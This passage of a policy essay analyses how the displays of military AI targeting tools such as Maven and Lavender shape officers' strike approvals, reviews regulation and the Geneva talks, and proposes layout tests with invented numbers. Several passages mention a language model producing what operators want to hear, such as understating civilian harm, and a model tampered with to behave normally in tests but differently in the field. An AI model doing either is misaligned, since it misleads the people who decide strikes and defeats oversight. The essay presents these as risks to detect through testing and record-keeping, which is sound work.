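- Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* said that Claude ranks them by strategic importance, without giving a source.
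- A columnist in Pakistan Observer's *AI-enabled war on Iran* listed type, threat level and urgency as the criteria.

As the example of the five targets showed, different sorting rules can put different targets at the top. A list sorted only by strategic importance would keep a target at the same rank even after new footage made its identification doubtful, whereas a list that combined all the reasons might move it down. Outsiders cannot tell whether Maven's ranking reflects the reasons that matter without knowing its sorting rule.

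The Zambian Observer also reported that software assesses the legal grounds for a strike before a human sees the option. If that is right, officers may assume that any option on the screen has been legally cleared. Software could usefully report that a building is on a list of protected sites, but simply labeling a strike "lawful" would hide the proportionality judgment that the officer is supposed to make.

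Users can also ask Maven questions in ordinary language. A language model may describe the same truck differently when an officer rephrases the question, a problem that fixed labels don't have. In April 2026 the Pentagon was planning to replace Claude with a model from another company, and a new model could make the same evidence sound more certain or less certain. Any claim that the answers are stable would need retesting after such a change.

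Officers may have fewer screens to compare. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Using one system can spare officers from copying information between programs and making errors in the process. It may also mean that a misleading label reaches everyone, with no second program to check it against.

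A dispute about approval times has begun here too, on much thinner evidence than in Israel. The Pakistan Observer columnist calculated that commanders had about 45 seconds for each strike by dividing an hour by 80 targets, a rate he credits to Wikipedia. Even a reliable rate for processing targets would not show how long the person approving a strike had to think. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 20 commanders approving them in parallel would each have almost half an hour per strike, and staff may have prepared many of the targets long before the war.

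The totals are unreliable too. O'Connor gives 13,000 targets after a month, while the columnist gives more than 15,000 by the thirteenth day. Comparing the roughly 1,000 strikes on the first day with the more than 1,000 strike options that NDTV says Maven generated doesn't show that officers approved nearly everything, because the two figures come from different accounts and neither includes the number of recommendations that officers rejected.

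American strikes hit a girls' school in Minab and killed children, according to NDTV. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer's view doesn't establish what was on a screen. To blame the display, an investigator would need to know whether the building was on a target list, what label it had, how old the information was and whether anyone could see that it was a school. Outdated records, a misleading label or a weapon that missed could each explain the strike, but only the misleading label would clearly be a fault in the framing.

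### Options that never appear

Eli Talbert's *The Triage Trap* (2026) distinguishes automation bias from an earlier problem, in which the software filters out alternatives before anyone can weigh them. An officer with automation bias sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a screen full of buildings on which the software highlights one, until the commander's task becomes approving or rejecting it. A display that filters out options fails the sensitivity condition for every fact about them, since none of those facts can change what the officer sees.

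The force of the complaint about Lavender's threshold depends on how carefully officers review the list. A lower threshold gives officers who study every case more possible targets to consider, including doubtful ones they can reject. But it can put more civilians at risk when being on the list nearly amounts to approval.

A target list can also leave out the option of not striking at all. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems don't address whether more strikes bring victory. An officer could judge every recommendation carefully without ever having to consider that question.

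### Influence or instruction

No public study has varied the display of a fielded targeting tool and measured what officers then approved. The reports from Gaza and Iran show that displays had opportunities to influence officers, but not how many decisions they changed. The effect of the display is especially hard to isolate in Gaza because so much changed at once. According to Abraham's sources, in the first weeks the army altered its targeting rules, the civilian deaths it would accept and the checks it required, while many of the officers were grieving for people killed on 7 October. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. His reaction may be an effect of the software, but the order of a list could hardly have caused it.

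Military records could help distinguish between some of these explanations. If officers were judging the cases, they should have rejected a larger share whenever the threshold fell and weaker cases reached them. In the invented example, the share of mistakes on the list rises from 10 to nearly 16 percent. If the rejection rate stayed level, the officers were probably approving whatever the list contained. The records still wouldn't show whether the display or their orders led them to do so, unless some officers had worked under the same orders with a different display.

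## What designers of targeting tools should have to show

Before a targeting tool is used in a war, the armed force that buys it can test how changes to the screen affect what officers approve. Outsiders can't run this test on a fielded tool. Existing rules don't require armed forces to run it. Most of the rules concern autonomous weapons, and the few that cover software that only recommends targets emphasize training users more than testing the screen.

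### Rules, declarations and design standards

The main American rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and that their interfaces be readily understandable to trained operators. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that the directive doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence or ranks targets for a commander. They think such tools have escaped scrutiny because people wrongly assume that software which only shapes a decision leaves human judgment intact.

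They seem to be right about headquarters software under the directive's definitions, though the boundary is odd. A semi-autonomous weapon can include software that finds possible targets and cues them to its operator. So a gunsight that draws a box around a truck comes under the directive, while a headquarters screen that draws the same box apparently doesn't.

The non-binding 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers military AI in general, including targeting tools. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. On automation bias, it urges states to train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand what the systems can and can't do. An army could follow this advice by running a good course and still leave a meaningless red box on every target. *Automation bias in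 the AI Act* identifies a similar gap in the EU's law on civilian AI, which requires providers of high-risk systems to enable users to be aware of automation bias but does too little about how design and context cause it.

Human-factors standards go into more detail about screens. Under the American design standard MIL-STD-1472, green means that a condition is satisfactory and the operator may proceed, and flashing red is for emergencies. Britain's Defence Standard 00-251 requires suppliers to manage human factors as part of a project. Such standards keep text legible and colours consistent across machines, but they don't specify what should make a light turn green. The traffic light that a soldier described in Gaza could meet a colour code and still turn green during a power cut.

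### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats came close to writing a rule about displays in the talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which a group of governmental experts holds under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, calls on states to take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" and to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces".

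The draft applies only to autonomous weapons, so it leaves out the officer who accepts or rejects one recommendation after another. That officer is the person most exposed to automation bias, though someone who activates an autonomous weapon can trust it too much as well. "Understandable" is also a weak requirement, because an officer can easily understand the word "confirmed" in red capitals, whatever the evidence behind it.

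The group argued over these passages at its last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, Ukraine wanted states to be told that they "must" reduce bias, because reducing bias is part of taking precautions in attack. That argument would also apply to targeting tools, since the rule of precautions binds anyone who plans an attack, whatever software they use. Australia wanted systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. Britain wanted the people who make decisions about a system to be able to get an explanation of its outputs.

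The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the result as significantly watered down. Under pressure from states including Russia and the United States, the group removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons, although any future rule about displays would need most of those terms.

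Another change bears on authorship. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, by a Korean campaigner who attended the talks, reports that "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment". The United States led the states that wanted control first. Egypt objected that control means little without judgment, and that with control first, a state might claim to comply just by fitting a machine with a safety device. The new order stayed, but Ireland and Norway won a sentence requiring humans to exercise judgment "regardless of how control is exercised". That judgment concerns which measures will keep the weapon's use lawful, so a commander could exercise it in advance, by limiting the area where the weapon operates, without judging any particular strike.

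Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes how targeting tools might come under the text after all. The adopted definition covers a combination of weapons and other technology that is *capable* of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operator. Sari thinks a literal reading could include parts of a network just because they are able to contribute. If so, a tool that an army has linked to weapons able to fire on its output might count as part of an autonomous weapon, even if officers always approve the strikes. It is unclear whether the diplomats intended anything like this.

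In November the convention's review conference had to decide what to do with the report. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Løvold (2026), who campaigns for a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both phrases were gone from the text by 3:30 on the last morning. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the experts may still recommend making the instrument a binding protocol.

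The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. Its working paper for the September session, ICRC (2026), recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by their nature. Those weapons could not then target a farmer's truck that soldiers were using. The recommendations don't address the displays of targeting tools, but they would make those displays more important. Cases that depend on how people are using an object, or on who somebody is, would go to a human, who will often be looking at a screen.

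### Five demands on the designer

None of these texts requires a designer to show how a display affects the officer's decisions. The arguments about neutrality support a stricter standard. Nobody can fairly blame a designer for choosing some order, wording and emphasis, but the designer should be able to justify each choice by reasons for or against the strike.

A list should therefore display its ordering rule and the decision-relevant reason for it, for example "sorted by how soon each target is likely to leave, because the chance to strike may pass". A designer who tries to give such a reason for sorting by flying time will find that the list belongs on a scheduling screen. Even critics such as Rosen and Anderson-Samways overlook this. They imagine software that gives analysts a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each, but they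 never mention what the ranking is based on. An analyst using it could check almost everything about a target except the reason for its rank.

Labels should not go beyond the evidence. A designer can list what would make a fixed label false and confirm that the tool checks for each item. This is harder with text from a language model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that such a model may produce what operators want to hear, for instance by understating expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Engineers can test for this without involving officers by giving the software the same evidence 100 times, varying only what the user appears to want, and comparing the wording. If "several people nearby" becomes "minimal civilian presence" when the user seems impatient, something other than the evidence is affecting the description.

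The commander should set any weights on which reasonable officers disagree. In the same imagined scenario, the software proposes strike options "optimized to minimize risk to civilians and friendly forces". Sometimes no option minimises both. Suppose a low approach carries one expected civilian death and a 6 percent chance of losing a crew of two, and a high approach carries two expected civilian deaths and a 1 percent chance of losing the crew. Flying low adds 0.1 expected deaths among the crew and avoids one among civilians. The software will recommend flying high only if its formula counts a crew member's death as more than ten times as bad as a civilian's. A commander may have a view about that number, but can't tell from the word "optimized" that the formula contains one. The tool should show both options with both risks, or let the commander fix the weight in advance and print it beside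 the recommendation. It could also show how far the weight can move before the recommendation changes, as with the ranking of the five targets.

Designers should also test for influences that researchers have already found, such as those of order, highlighting and the stated source of a recommendation. They should run these tests on their own display, with officers like those who will use it, because a vendor that could easily measure its layout's effects has little excuse for not knowing them.

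Finally, the tool should record what the officer saw: the order of the list, the exact words and colours, the software version, which panels the officer opened and for how long. People usually request records of how the software produced its output instead. In Geneva, Britain's delegate explained "traceable" as the ability to reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output. Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for logs and readable traces of the software's reasoning. Those records could show why the tool recommended the truck, but not whether the report about the family living at the farm was four clicks away. With a saved screen, investigators can also show other officers the same case with one fact changed.

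Records can make officers more compliant if headquarters uses them badly. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point out that an officer who overrides a recommendation risks personal blame if the override goes wrong, while one who accepts it can blame the machine. If reviewers open the log only after a rejected target turns out to have been dangerous, officers will learn to approve recommendations. Reviewers should also examine approvals at random, including those that drew no complaint.

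### Two tests with invented numbers

Two kinds of trial could show whether a display meets the conditions of stability and sensitivity in practice. An *invariance test* changes the layout but keeps the facts the same, and checks whether officers approve at the same rate. A *sensitivity test* keeps the layout but changes a decision-relevant fact, and checks whether approvals move in the right direction. The conditions concern what a display conveys, which the tests measure indirectly, through what officers do.

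For the invariance test, suppose a headquarters divides 400 officers into two groups of 200 at random. Both groups judge the same strike, with two expected civilian deaths, from the same facts. The first group sees a layout with the target at the top of the list in a red box, and 124 officers (62 percent) approve. The second sees it halfway down in a grey box, and 96 (48 percent) approve. The gap is 14 percentage points, and its 95 percent margin of error is

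1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.48 × 0.52/200) ≈ 0.097

or about 10 points either way. Chance in dividing up the officers could plausibly account for a difference of that size, so the real gap probably lies between about 4 and 24 points. It comes from the layout alone, since nothing else differed between the groups except by chance.

A gap of 14 points suggests that at least 14 officers in 100 would decide this case differently with the other layout. The number could be higher, because the red box might make some officers more likely to approve and others less likely, and these effects would partly cancel. The test doesn't show which layout is better. The red box might make officers too willing to approve, or the grey one might make them overlook a good target.

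For the sensitivity test, another 200 officers see the first layout with only the expected civilian deaths changed, from 2 to 12. Of these, 118 (59 percent) approve, compared with 62 percent when the figure was 2. The real change probably lies between a rise of about 7 percentage points and a fall of about 13, so the result is indistinguishable from no change.

This display fails both tests. Changing only the layout affects how often people approve strikes, while a sixfold increase in expected deaths hardly does.

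The second failure needs more care than the first, because failing to detect a change doesn't show that there was none. A headquarters should decide in advance how large a fall it expects, using a strike for which its own lawyers think 12 deaths would usually change the answer. If the expected fall is at least 20 points, the display clearly fails, since the largest fall that fits the data well is about 13 points.

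A rough calculation also suggests that many officers never took in the number of expected deaths. Suppose the strike's probability times its value comes to 5 points, and officers approve when that exceeds the points they subtract for all the expected deaths. With 2 deaths, everyone who subtracts less than 2.5 points per death approves. With 12, only those who subtract less than about 0.42 do. If approvals really fell by just 3 percentage points, only 3 officers in 100 would subtract between 0.42 and 2.5 points per death, while 59 would subtract less and 38 would subtract more. That split seems less likely than many officers missing the number.

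The headquarters can check this by asking officers afterwards how many civilians they expected to die. It can also give another group the same facts on a plain sheet of paper with no time limit. If approvals fall from 62 to 25 percent in that group, the problem is the screen or the time limit. If they fall only to 59 percent, the officers understood the number and didn't think it mattered. A better display won't fix that, and their commander and lawyers need to know.

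A vendor can also pass an invariance test dishonestly by testing too few officers. With 50 officers per layout, 31 approvals against 24 gives the same 62 and 48 percent, but the gap could plausibly be anywhere from minus 5 to plus 33 points. The vendor could then truthfully report "no statistically significant difference". To pass, a vendor should have to show that the whole range of plausible gaps falls inside a limit set beforehand. With a limit of 5 points, that takes about 770 officers per layout, even if the observed gap is exactly zero.

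Few armies can spare 1,540 targeting officers for a trial, but each officer can judge many cases, with the layouts assigned at random. If 100 officers judged 16 cases each, they would produce 1,600 judgments. Judgments by the same person tend to be similar, so the analysis has to allow for that, which the study of Marines reading battle maps failed to do.

### Comparing officers with an ideal decision-maker

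The invariance test can't show which of two layouts is better, but a method from research on charts and graphs can, at least for questions of fact. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, propose comparing people who use a display with an imaginary person who draws exactly the right conclusions from it. The comparison needs a rule for scoring decisions. The imaginary person's score without the display is the baseline, their score with it is the benchmark, and the difference is the most the display could be worth to anybody.

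In an example that ignores bystanders, a tool scores 50 trucks at 0.9 and 50 at 0.1. The scores are accurate, so 45 trucks in the first group and 5 in the second are military. Approving a strike on a military truck earns one point, approving one on a civilian truck loses three, and rejecting a truck earns nothing. Without the display, the ideal officer knows only that half the trucks are military, and so rejects them all and earns 0 points. With the display, the ideal officer approves strikes on the 50 trucks scored at 0.9 and earns 45 − 15 = 30 points.

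Suppose that real officers using the first layout approve 40 of the trucks scored at 0.9 and 10 of those scored at 0.1, and that the approved trucks have the same mix as the group they came from. The officers score 36 − 12 = 24 points on the high-scoring trucks and 1 − 27 = −26 on the low-scoring ones. Their total of −2 is slightly worse than the 0 they would get by rejecting every truck. With the second layout they approve the same 40 high-scoring trucks and none of the others, and score 24. The ideal officer would score 30 with either layout, because both contain the same information. So the invariance test would detect a difference between the layouts, and the benchmark shows that the second is much better but still 6 points below the ideal.

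Wu and colleagues also separate two ways of losing points. People may fail to get the information from the display, or they may get it and choose badly. If officers who approve a truck scored at 0.1 believe it is probably military, the display has misled them. If they know it is probably civilian and approve it anyway, the designer can't do much about it.

The benchmark depends on the scoring rule, and somebody has to decide whether a mistaken strike loses three points or thirty. A headquarters can reasonably settle on a number when the task is identifying a truck. Proportionality has no agreed score, so there is no ideal officer to compare with. The sensitivity test still works there because it doesn't require an exact weight for civilian deaths. Anyone who gives them any weight should be less willing to approve a strike as the expected number rises.

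### Objections to testing

Combat may leave no time for careful reading, so the trial, which takes place beforehand, should use the time limits that officers will actually face. If approvals fall by 40 points when officers have three minutes and by 3 points when they have 20 seconds, headquarters has learned roughly how long the screen takes to read. It can then simplify the screen, allow more time, or stop using the tool for decisions that must be made faster.

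Amoroso and colleagues usefully distinguish shortages of time that are inherent in a situation from those that commanders create. A nuclear missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and no order can change that. In Gaza, according to the press reports they rely on, analysts felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced, so the time pressure came from headquarters. Faster software doesn't necessarily help even when the shortage is inherent, since somebody still has to check its output. If it detects a launch four minutes sooner but checking the detection takes five, the people deciding have lost a minute. When there is no time to judge a case, a commander has to decide in advance which situations call for an immediate response. That commander is then responsible for the decision, so the commander's display is the one to test.

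Results may also vary between units. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, so a display could pass with one group and fail with another. An average gap of 14 points might come from gaps of 4 in one unit and 24 in another, although in small units much of that difference could be chance. Volunteers may also be more careful than their peers. Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey. These are reasons to run more trials with officers from the units that will use the tool, and to have headquarters choose the officers instead of relying on volunteers. The trials also need repeating after some months, because people tend to stop checking software that is nearly always right.

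Setting the pass mark is a value judgment, like setting the threshold for showing the truck. If the limit on the effect of layout is 5 percentage points, up to 50 of every 1,000 recommendations could be approved because of the layout rather than the facts. The people responsible for the strikes should decide whether that is acceptable and write down the limit before they see the tool's results. They could start by running the same tests on the spreadsheets and slides that the tool is meant to replace. A display that sways officers more than the old slides did would need some other large advantage to be worth buying.

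Vendors may design their tools to pass the test. If they know that the test varies the number of civilian deaths, they can print that figure in large type and leave the age of the footage in a corner. The testers should therefore be independent of the vendor, choose which facts to vary from the whole list of decision-relevant reasons, and not announce their choices. They should report the worst result along with the average, because one hidden fact can be decisive. Each test is also easy to pass on its own. Officers who see a blank screen will give the same answers in every layout. A siren that sounds for 12 deaths will lower approvals, but the noise might lower them even if it sounded for no reason.

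A vendor can also change the software after it has passed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a worse possibility, in which someone tampers with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but differently under particular conditions in the field. Repeating the trial after each update would catch ordinary changes, but catching tampering would require regular checks on the records of what officers actually saw.

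### Control, distance and authorship

The tests can give some substance to a proposal by Amoroso and colleagues, who want to extend meaningful human control from autonomous weapons to decision support. Their condition is that decision-makers must be able to:

- assess whether what the software claims to perceive is true
- form considered, well-informed judgments about its recommendations
- evaluate the likely real-world effects of acting on them
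- filter the information and advice it gives

They add that interfaces should present output in a form people can interpret, avoid overloading them, and slow them down when they make high-stakes judgments. Armies should also assign responsibilities clearly and train officers to be sceptical of the software. They would like a treaty to require all this and regard national doctrine and military manuals as second best. After the November conference, the second-best route looks much more realistic, since a defence ministry can write a test into a contract without anyone's consent. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly want the Pentagon to set standards for the systems it buys.

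Their condition describes what officers must be able to do, but not how to find out whether they can. A sensitivity test can partly check this. If approvals don't change with the number of expected deaths, officers aren't evaluating the effects of the strike, whatever their training records show. Filtering is harder to test, because officers can't reject or question anything the software never showed them.

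Slowing officers down also frames the recommendation. Designers can defend a delay if they have a good reason for it, such as the number of people at risk, and officers know the rule. A random delay, or one that applies only to rejecting a recommendation, would be hard to defend.

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), the engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that a weapon's interface can act as a "moral buffer", which distances operators from the consequences of their actions and lets them feel that the machine is responsible. She draws on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which people obeyed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks. About 65 percent gave the maximum shock when the victim was in another room, compared with 40 percent when the victim was in the same room. She also discusses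 the Patriot air defence system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, killing three airmen. Its operators had about ten seconds to veto the computer's decision.

Feeling responsible for a decision is different from being its author. An officer may weigh every reason for a strike and feel nothing, while another feels terrible about a strike they approved because of a false label. Still, emotional distance could weaken judgment. "CIV: 3" and "three people asleep in the farmhouse" may describe the same estimate, but the second is much harder to ignore.

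Cummings's concern complicates the invariance test. Suppose approvals fall by 14 points when a tool replaces "CIV: 3" with a photograph of the farmhouse and its washing line. The display has failed the test. But the photograph may have helped officers grasp a fact that the abbreviation let them ignore, or it may have moved them in a way that three deaths in an unphotographed house would not. The plain sheet of paper can help decide which explanation is right. If officers with time to think approve at about the same rate as those who saw the photograph, the abbreviation was probably the problem.

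A display can pass all of these tests without making any particular officer the author of a decision. The results describe groups, and an individual in a group that responds well to the facts may still be copying a colleague or clicking at random. Officers can also respond to the right facts by obeying a rule they have never thought about, such as "approve anything under five deaths". Their approvals would fall sharply between 2 deaths and 12, and the display would pass, but whoever wrote the rule would have decided how many deaths are acceptable. To find that out, someone has to ask the officers for their reasons and read their orders.
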